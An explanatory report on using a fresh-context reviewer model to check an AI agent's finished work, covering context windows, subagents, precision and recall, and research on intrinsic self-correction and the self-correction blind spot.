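# Using a fresh-context reviewer model to check an AI agent's own output

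## What is a fresh-context reviewer, and how is its work measured?

A fresh-context reviewer is a second run of a language model, often the same model, that checks an AI agent's finished work without seeing the conversation that produced it. The reviewer receives the work and a prompt, and reports what is wrong. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, reading files, running commands, writing something and looking at the result before it continues. People can use a fresh-context reviewer instead of the easiest check, which is to ask the same agent, in the same conversation, whether it missed anything. Most writing on the practice concerns code, but the practice applies equally well to proofs and reports.

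In this report, the producing agent is the model that made the work, along with its tools and conversation history. The artifact is the finished work it hands over. Same-session self-review happens inside the conversation that produced the artifact, and fresh-context review happens outside it.

The choice between them matters because agents now write more than people can read. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, start from that gap in describing the reviewer OpenAI trained for its coding agent, Codex. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes awaiting a merge) that agents wrote for popular repositories. Of these, 84% had either no recorded review or review by agents alone. Maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is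 probably lower. Often, too, the reviewer is the author in a different role: OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, so a weakness in that model could let a bug through twice. Nor does adding an AI reviewer obviously relieve the humans. In a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no correlation between using AI review and having less trouble keeping up with the volume. (That is only a correlation. The teams with the most to review may also be the ones that turn to AI review.)

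### Context, turns, sessions and subagents

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments roughly the size of a short word. Its context window is all the text it can draw on while it generates a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, compares the window to working memory and gives the largest size as a million tokens. Besides the conversation, an agent's window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tool definitions, the contents of each file the agent opens and the output of each command it runs.

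A turn is one input and the model's output. At every turn, the software sends the model the whole history with the new message at the end, and the model's response is added to the history for the next turn. A session is a series of turns that share this growing history. If an agent has spent an hour on a change and the user asks "did you miss anything?", the model reads that question after an hour's worth of text. On Anthropic's recent models, that text includes the model's own earlier reasoning by default, though some older ones drop it.

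All of this text bears on what comes next because the model generates one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. Write $c$ for the context and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the tokens of a review. Then

$$P(y \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The context $c$ appears in every factor. In same-session self-review, it contains the user's request, the reasoning, the abandoned attempts, the artifact and the request to check it. In fresh-context review, it can be as little as a review prompt and the artifact. The model's weights are the same in both cases, but the probabilities of the possible reviews differ. If the history contains a confident remark that the login system already covers some risk, a review that agrees with it is a natural continuation of the text. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides, makes this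 argument for reviewing in a new session. The argument is based on how the model generates text, and the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

A fresh session removes the author's account of the work and also shortens the text, so either change could be responsible if reviews improve. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that the transformer, the architecture behind these models, relates every token to every other, which makes $n^2$ pairs for $n$ tokens, and that models retrieve information less accurately as the context grows, a problem engineers call context rot. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical production session at 50,000 tokens or more and a review session at about 5,000. By that estimate, the reviewer has about a hundredth as many pairs to relate.

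An agent can open a fresh context itself by launching a subagent, a separate instance of a model with its own context window, prompt and tool permissions, which does one task and returns only the result. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, starts with the project's standing notes and a task message that the main agent writes. The producing agent therefore briefs its own reviewer, and a brief such as "I've fixed the login problem, please confirm" brings back some of the context that the separation was meant to remove. An ordinary new session can also carry over earlier context, because Claude Code loads notes that the model wrote during earlier sessions, as Anthropic shows in a walk-through of what fills the window before the user types anything. Forks and resumed subagents don't provide a fresh review, because a fork is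 a subagent that inherits the entire conversation, and a resumed subagent keeps its own full history, including any earlier review it did.

### One review, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to add a web endpoint (a server address that programs send requests to) where customers can download an invoice as a PDF. Early in the session, the user mentions that the site already handles logins. The agent writes the code, tries it with a sample customer, and gets the right PDF. But the code fetches any invoice whose number appears in the address, without checking that it belongs to the customer making the request.

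Song divides the procedure into production, export, review and integration. After production, the user (or a script) exports the change without the conversation. In Git, the standard version-control tool, the command `git diff --staged > change.diff` writes the added and removed lines to a file, known as a diff.

A new session then receives that file and a review prompt. Song's prompt covers five points: whether the facts and technical claims are right, whether the artifact contradicts itself, whether it would work in its intended environment, whether its audience could misread it, and whether anything important is missing. For each problem, the reviewer must give a location, a description, a type, a severity and a suggested fix. Removing the history removes useful knowledge as well as misleading reassurance. In the invoice case, the reviewer sees a function that takes a number and returns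 a file, without the reassuring remark about logins that came before it. It may well report that any logged-in customer can fetch a stranger's invoice by changing the number. It may also wrongly report that nothing limits how many requests a customer can send, because the limit is set by a gateway in front of the server, which isn't in the diff.

In the last phase, the findings go back to the producing agent, or to another session, for repair. If the producing agent gets them, it weighs them with its whole history in context. That history may help it correctly dismiss the complaint about request limits, but it could also lead it to dismiss the valid complaint about strangers' invoices, because the user said that logins were taken care of.

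### Four choices that advice tends to bundle

Whoever sets up such a review chooses what the reviewer sees, what it is told to do, which model it is, and what tools it has. These choices are independent, but practical guides often recommend them as a package. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code describes an "adversarial review step" in which a subagent sees only the diff and some criteria and is told to report gaps, so the context and the instruction change together. GitLab, which sells a software development platform, puts "independent or adversarial review" under one heading and recommends a separate model, or at least a separate session. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a product that lets Claude Code users request an adversarial review from OpenAI's system, which changes both the model and the instruction. Any of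 these may work better than asking the agent that produced the work to look again. But a team that adopts the package and finds more bugs won't know which change helped, and neither Anthropic nor GitLab supports its advice with measurements of each change's separate effect.

A reviewer can see the full conversation, the original request plus the artifact, the artifact plus a list of requirements, or the artifact alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that Song's comparison of fresh and same-session review changes both whether the conversation is present and whether the reviewer can see the request. Without the request, a reviewer can spot code that will crash but can't tell that the user wanted a PDF and got a spreadsheet.

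The instruction can be neutral, like Song's five points, or fault-seeking, such as asking the reviewer to find ways the work fails or could be abused. Adversarial review means review under a fault-seeking instruction, whatever context the reviewer has. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. The instruction can also set how much to report. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewers guidelines that ranged from reporting only the most critical, certain breakages to sharing as many findings as possible.

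The reviewer can be the same model that produced the work, a different version of it, or another company's model. If it is the same model, a new session starts without the earlier conversation but keeps whatever the model learned in training, including its misconceptions.

Tools let a reviewer find information it wasn't given. With only a diff, it must reason from the changed lines. With access to the repository, it can look up what else calls the changed function, and if it can execute code, it can test a suspicion before reporting it. Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer both abilities and found that it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. They report the two abilities together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. In the invoice case, a reviewer with repository access might have found the gateway's configuration and not complained about request limits.

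Later sections test these choices one at a time, as far as the experiments allow.

### Counting faults and false alarms

Say the invoice change contains five real faults. The reviewer reports four findings, and two of them are real.

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real: 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports: 2 out of 5, or 40%. The two findings that don't describe real faults are false alarms. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number, their harmonic mean:

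$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 + 0.4} \approx 44\%.$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so it is hard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one. A reviewer that reports a single finding, which is one of the five faults, has 100% precision and 20% recall. The ordinary average of those is 60%, but the F1 is 33%. A reviewer that lists forty findings, including all five faults, has 100% recall, 12.5% precision and an F1 of 22%.

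F1 gives equal weight to precision and recall, and people who have to read the findings may not. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall for precision, on the grounds that developers bypass a noisy reviewer. They judge a finding by its expected value. With $p$ for the probability that the finding is correct, that is

$$p \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{checking}} - (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

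In an invented example, catching a real bug early saves an hour, checking a finding takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. Reporting a finding then saves time on average when $p$, the probability that it is correct, is above about 21%. If the finding is a typo in a comment and fixing it saves two minutes, reporting it loses time even if the reviewer is certain to be right, because checking it takes five. Since these times can differ between teams, two teams could reasonably want different settings for the same reviewer.

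Some reviewers only pass or reject the work, without listing faults. The serious mistake for them is a wrong acceptance, which means passing work that is wrong. A reviewer can have low recall without making this mistake. If it finds two of the five faults in the invoice change and rejects the change, it has missed most of the faults but has not made a wrong acceptance. Some papers call a wrong acceptance a "false positive", but studies of code review use that phrase for a false alarm, so it is best avoided. Other reviewers give a score, and a common measure of their work is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. AUROC is 0.5 for random scoring and 1 for a perfect ranking.

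All these measures depend on someone knowing which faults are real. Song planted five errors in each of 30 artifacts and had a program match the reviewer's findings to them by location, shared keywords and error type. Planting gives an exact count, but if the reviewer finds a genuine error that nobody planted, it is counted as a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on issues that people had already confirmed in OpenAI's code, and they point out that such a test cannot show whether a reviewer's new findings are correct.

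Recall can also mean something else. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a company's account of its own review bot, defines it as the share of the suggestions in the final code that came from the bot rather than from human reviewers. Suppose that in the invoice change the bot catches two faults, a human catches one more, the author fixes all three, and nobody notices the remaining two. By the OpenHands definition the bot's recall is 67%. By the usual definition it is 40%, because the two unnoticed faults count as well.

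## Can a language model correct its own work without outside help?

Intrinsic self-correction means that a model revises its answer without outside information such as test results or tool output. Researchers have measured it since the early 2020s, mostly on puzzles and questions with known answers. Revising usually made the reasoning of 2023 models worse. Newer models often improve their answers by revising, mainly on tasks where they can check an answer against conditions stated in the question.

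### Early optimism

In one early success, a model chose among its own answers. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had two OpenAI models attempt each problem several times and then test each candidate answer by working backwards. Suppose Ana has 10 apples, Ben has 8, and the problem asks how many more Ana has. One attempt gives 2 and another gives 18. The method rewrites each answer as a statement, hides one of the original numbers, such as Ana's 10, and asks the model to recover it. If Ben has 8 apples and Ana has 2 more, Ana has 10, which matches the problem. If she has 18 more, she has 26, which doesn't. For arithmetic, the method hides each number in turn, repeats the test several times and keeps the candidate with the most matches.

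On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, this raised the stronger model's accuracy from 60.8% to 65.1%, but the weaker model's only from 13.8% to 13.9%. A simpler method called self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, brought the stronger model to 78.0%. Adding backward checking to self-consistency raised that by only 0.3 points. The model never revised its work, because backward checking only picks among finished answers.

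In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, then gave feedback on it and rewrote it for up to four rounds. The feedback prompt contained worked examples, the task and the latest draft, and the rewriting prompt also included every earlier draft and comment. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. GPT-4 produced faster code for 36.0% of programs with this process, compared with 27.3% without it. In dialogue, its refined replies won 74.6% of comparisons and the originals won 25.4%.

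Several of the largest gains, including the one in dialogue, were in how often people or GPT-4 preferred the output. On maths, the three models gained only 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model that its answer was wrong. So the models could often improve a reply's style, but they rarely detected their own errors in maths.

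### What happened without the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some well-known successes in self-correction had depended on access to the correct answers. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the key and stopped the revision as soon as they matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one and got another try after each wrong one. Success under this procedure takes very little ability on multiple-choice questions. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) points out that anything that avoids repeating an answer will solve a question with $n$ options after at most $n-1$ rejections.

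Huang and colleagues tested revision with and without the answer key. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The models answered HotpotQA from memory. The figures are percentages of correct answers. They ran only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the key.

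| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
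| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

After two reviews without the answer key, every score is lower than it was for the first answers. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4-Turbo answered 200 questions from each set, so its final loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K is three questions. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,221 questions in the CommonSenseQA set, and its fall from 75.8% to 41.8% can't be chance. The wording of the review prompt changed the size of the loss, but no wording that Huang and colleagues tried produced a gain. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, it ended only half a point below its first answers on both tests.

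Reviews also cost money, so a fair test compares them with other uses of the same number of model calls. Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate this way, with several copies of a model criticising one another's answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies debating for two rounds produced nine responses and reached 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

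The paper doesn't make the same comparison for a model reviewing its own answer, but its figures suggest that voting would have done better. One round of review takes three calls and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy. Voting among three separate answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of the model to 82.5%. Voting is harder to use on an agent's work, however, because two correct reports or code changes rarely match the way two correct numbers do.

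Huang and colleagues found another problem in one of Self-Refine's tasks, writing text that uses 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly require the text to include all of them, but in the feedback step the model was asked which were missing. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, more than Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. A review can therefore look useful merely because its prompt contains an instruction that the author of the work never received.

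### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that fails to correct its own work may have missed the error or been unable to repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and multi-step arithmetic, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Five models then had to name that step or report that there was no mistake. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time. People with no special expertise annotated four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly, so the mistakes in those tasks weren't obscure.

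For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The model wrote a different version of that step and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%, so some of the gain came from trying again. On most tasks, though, knowing the location roughly doubled the share of wrong answers corrected, or increased it further.

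Four of the five models in the error-finding test were judging another model's solutions, so a reluctance to find fault with their own work can't explain their poor results. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also have trouble locating mistakes in students' maths solutions, even when given a reference solution.

Revision can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 was asked how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. It correctly answered $75. When asked to review its answer and find problems with it, the model wrote that it had miscalculated and gave a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues think revision causes errors on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, so a request to reconsider can push the model towards one of them.

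Whether revision pays depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it breaks. The accuracy after revision is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$a < \frac{f}{f+b}.$$

In one of Tyen and colleagues' tasks, tracking shuffled objects, revision fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and broke 6.7% of right ones when the mistake's location was supplied. At those rates, revision would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but it would lower one of 99% to 92.8%, because almost all the answers would already be right. The break-even point is a starting accuracy of about 87%. A strong agent therefore needs a more careful reviewer than a weak one. For GPT-4, which started at 95.5% on GSM8K, breaking one right answer in twenty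 would have cancelled out the gain from fixing every wrong one.

### When checking is easier than solving

The hope behind self-correction is that recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding it. This is true of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle may take many false starts, but checking a filled grid only requires confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the grid matches the printed clues.

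Computer scientists study the same gap between finding and checking an answer in SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds. With 30 variables there are more than a billion combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula.

If a model misremembers where a politician was born, the answer has no parts to check separately. The model can only consult its memory again, and that memory produced the mistake. A longer answer is sometimes easier to check because it breaks into simpler questions. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of politicians born in New York. A model can check each name by recalling where that person was born, which is easier than producing the whole list correctly.

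Their survey covers research up to May 2024. Under fair conditions, they found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. Many apparent successes had used the answer key or started from a weak first prompt. The exceptions were answers that split into parts, like the list of politicians, and tasks where the model can easily verify the result, such as writing a sentence that contains five given words. They also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, and after training on large feedback datasets, often of more than 100,000 examples. Like Tyen and colleagues, they conclude that models can usually act on good feedback and that the hard part is producing it.

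A model can fail to check its own answers correctly even when the task is easy to check in principle. Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, in which the solver colours a set of points so that no two linked points have the same colour. A short program can check a colouring by looping over the links. GPT-4 proposed a colouring, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with the criticism and all its earlier attempts in its context, for up to 15 rounds. With this self-checking, its success rate on 100 problems fell from 16% to 2%.

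The fall is explained by GPT-4's poor judging. Stechly and colleagues examined its verdicts on 500 colourings and found that it had rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, while a program that rejected everything would have scored 76%. Its criticisms also mentioned links that didn't exist. GPT-4 judged the colourings in a separate query, so moving the check out of the conversation was evidently not enough to make it a competent judge of them.

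The exception was Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks, where self-critique raised success from 40% to 55%. GPT-4 judged those plans much more accurately, wrongly rejecting 15% of the good ones and accepting 19% of the bad ones. But when the researchers disguised the task by renaming its actions and objects, self-critique lowered success from 4% to zero, and GPT-4 rejected 100 of 103 correct plans. Stechly and colleagues suspect that such models retrieve approximate matches from their training instead of reasoning. If so, it wouldn't help them much that checking a plan is mathematically easy. The contrast between the two versions fits that explanation, but the results come from one model, and a later model could have learned to check properly.

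### What outside evidence changes

In the same experiments, Stechly and colleagues replaced GPT-4's judgement with a program that checked each solution correctly. Success on graph colouring rose to between 34% and 38%, depending on how much feedback the program gave. On Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, it rose from 5% to at least 36%.

They then removed the feedback and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, stopping when the checking program accepted an answer. This solved 40% of the colouring problems, compared with 14% when they took the most common of 15 answers without using the program. GPT-4 produced correct colourings fairly often but lacked a way to recognise them.

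Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little. Their colouring results support that, but their Blocksworld results don't. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time when told only that a plan was wrong, 87% when told the first faulty step, and 68% when it made repeated attempts without feedback. A detailed error report can apparently help if the model can use it.

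For code, the outside evidence usually comes from running it, which gives the agent information it didn't have when writing the first draft. Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback, despite their results on unaided revision. They describe unit tests (small programs that check one behaviour each) as a perfect verifier when the task fully specifies what the code should do.

Most real tasks don't come with a test that catches every fault. In the invoice example, the agent ran its code for a sample customer and got the right PDF. That was outside evidence, but it only showed that customers could download their own invoices. A test in which one customer requests another's invoice would have exposed the fault, but someone would have had to think of it first.

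A model can check facts by searching, much as it can check code by running it. It turns its answer into a query and compares the answer with the results. Kamoi and colleagues list a method called CRITIC among the successes when it has a code interpreter or web search, and among the failures when it has neither. They also warn that the comparison is misleading if the model can search only while checking, because an improvement may just show that search is useful, and the model could have searched before it answered. This distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a correct report, but it matters to someone deciding whether to add a review step, because giving the author the tool might achieve the same improvement with less computation.

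### Models that check themselves while they work

The models in the 2023 experiments had mostly learned to answer directly, and they checked their answers only when prompted again. In an update to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues describe a newer approach, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to correct itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned in this way to try different strategies and to recognise and repair its mistakes while reasoning. Such a model may have checked its first answer several times before giving it, so we can't tell from the 2023 results whether one more check would help.

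In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on SAT, other reasoning problems, word games and multiple-choice questions from the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The models got no outside information. The table gives percentages of all questions. The last row combines results from two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.

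| Model | SAT, before and after | HLE, before and after | HLE, wrong made right | HLE, right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

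On SAT, every model improved substantially or reached 100%, and none changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong. GPT-4, by contrast, failed to recognise a correct colouring. The tasks differ, so comparing the two results doesn't directly measure progress, but they do show that it is no longer safe to say in general that models can't correct themselves.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points overall on HLE, but it abandoned about three-quarters of its correct first answers (8.5% of all questions, out of the 11% it had right at first). A second pass like that resembles answering the question again more than checking the first answer. Gemini Pro abandoned about a quarter of its correct answers and gained 1.2 points overall. Of the five HLE gains, only those of DeepSeek and Gemini Flash Lite were statistically significant.

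Within BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, self-correction also tended to help more when answers were easier to verify. Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily an answer to each task could be verified, and these ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the improvement from self-correction. On BBEH's multiple-choice questions, Mistral and Claude Haiku did slightly worse after revising. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

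Stav and colleagues suggest that Gemini Pro may have gained less because it already checks itself as it reasons, so a further check adds little. They also point out that a model with a high starting score has less room to improve. Varying the amount of reasoning before the first answer would help separate these explanations, but they didn't do this. They also didn't compare the method with voting, so even where accuracy rose, it isn't clear that checking was a good use of the extra calls.

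Their tests didn't include writing code or long documents, which is most of what agents hand over for review. If the SAT result carries over to that work, an agent should be fairly good at rechecking requirements the user stated, such as returning the invoice as a PDF. The user's request didn't include the rule that customers mustn't see each other's invoices, so an agent rechecking the stated requirements could easily miss it.

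## Why does a model judge the same work more kindly when it appears as its own?

Language models often correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error alone in their own turn. They also tend to rate work more favourably when they have just produced it than when they see it in a new conversation. To test whether apparent authorship matters, researchers have to keep the text fixed and change only where it appears in the conversation. Experiments that compare a model's second answer with its first can't reveal these two effects.

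Chat software labels each part of a conversation with a role, such as user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. These labels and the writing style are the model's only evidence of who wrote each part. A researcher can use a technique called prefilling, which means writing a sentence, labeling it as the assistant's, and letting the model continue as if the sentence were its own.

### The same error in two places

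*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used prefilling to put identical errors in the model's turn and in the user's message. In a simple example, the user asked what 1 + 1 is, and the assistant's turn already contained the answer 3. The model ended its turn without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model replied in a new turn and corrected the sum. Neither version included a request to check the answer. The benchmark counts a response as correct if it reaches the right final answer despite the error.

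A model that fails in both positions may not know the answer. If it succeeds only when the error is in the user's message, it had the knowledge but didn't use it on its own turn. Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's own turn}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer 32% of the time when the error is in its own turn and 90% of the time when the user appears to have made it. The blind spot is $1 - 0.32/0.90$, or about 64%. Zero would mean the error's position made no difference, and a negative value would mean the model did better with errors in its own turn. Because the measure is a ratio, a model with accuracies of 3.2% and 9% would also have a blind spot of 64%, though it corrects very little in either position.

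Tsui built three datasets. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as which letter comes after A. The second has 1,313 solutions to grade-school maths problems, into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The third has 448 solutions to harder maths problems, with mistakes that a language model actually made. Tsui tested 14 open models on them, all of which answer without reasoning at length first. The blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, including accuracy when Tsui added a single word after the error.

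| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| User's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Own turn, then "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |
| Own turn, then "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Own turn, then "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

The models varied widely. When a trivial error was in the model's own turn, Llama 4 Scout recovered 97.6% of the time and Qwen3-14B 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui also tested, got 99.7% of the trivial questions right when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when the error was in its own turn. Its average blind spot was 41.4%. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

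The two positions differ in more than apparent authorship. In Tsui's examples, the answer in the model's own turn is already complete, so the model can naturally end the turn there, whereas a user's message always calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the role label from the position in the turn, and so makes a claim about conversational role, not authorship. Part of the 64.5% may therefore reflect a tendency to stop once an answer is complete.

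### Training data, "Wait" and the role label

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The example answers that developers use to train chat models are mostly polished and rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, so a model trained only on such answers has few examples of self-correction to learn from. To check this, Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of training examples, the median example contained none. In two collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

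If a model can correct its own errors but doesn't, a small prompt should be enough to make it do so. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, even though the word doesn't identify what is wrong. On the trivial questions, accuracy with "Wait" was even slightly higher than when the error appeared in the user's message.

But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer. Huang and colleagues' review prompts did make models abandon correct answers. About half of the trivial questions also have only two possible answers, such as which of two numbers is larger, so a model that rejects the given answer will get the right one.

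Training on corrections also reduced the blind spot. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning traces that included errors and their repair, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On school maths, its accuracy with the error in its own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy with the error in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also shrinks the blind spot, because the blind spot is measured relative to that accuracy. Without this fall, the blind spot on school maths after training would have been about 44% instead of the 35% that Tsui reports, so most of the improvement is real. More than 98% of the traces weren't about maths, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better arithmetic.

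Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message, and averaged the differences over $N$ errors:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{own turn}} - h_i^{\text{user's message}}\right).$$

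Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an error in its own turn moves the activations towards what they would be if the user had written the text, without changing the conversation. Subtracting a moderate multiple raised Llama's accuracy on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a shift of the same size in a random direction left it at 1.9%. The role label therefore helps cause the blind spot in this model, though 25.8% is far below the 65.2% accuracy for errors in the user's message.

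"Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Tsui suspects that models learn from ordinary text that a reconsideration usually follows such words. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a mathematical theory of the blind spot and of "Wait". However, the proof of its central threshold derives one inequality and then asserts the reverse, so the proof can't support the explanation.

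### Errors that the models made themselves

A planted error is often one the model wouldn't have made, so the model has a good chance of recognizing it. A natural error may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, which a new session can't fill.

Tsui tested this with errors that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected. When each model was shown its own wrong answers as external text, it corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the dataset. The rest stayed wrong even though they no longer appeared in the model's own turn.

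This result should lower expectations of fresh-context review. Song cites the 64.5% figure as a reason to expect a fresh session to help, but notes that the Cross-Context Review experiment doesn't measure the blind spot. The low recovery rate is more relevant to real errors, because a reviewer's main job is to find mistakes the producing agent made. Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure is specific to the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

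The low figures also have weaknesses. The samples ranged from 76 to 274 errors, and one estimate, 5.3%, has a margin of error of 5.1 points. The models were small, and many of the problems were hard. In one source, the models recovered from 10.5% to 12.5% of the errors when the two sets of competition-level problems were excluded.

Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. They don't cleanly measure the benefit of moving the text, because Tsui selected errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the original position was therefore zero, and any second attempt might have produced some of the recoveries. On the other hand, Tsui's standard user message doesn't include the request to look for faults that a reviewer normally gets.

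### Asking for a check without saying where to look

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and kept the problems on which the model carried on without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning and correct any wrong intermediate result. In the comparison condition, the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning. In the other conditions, they added an identical copy as a user's message, a tool's output or a memory note from the system.

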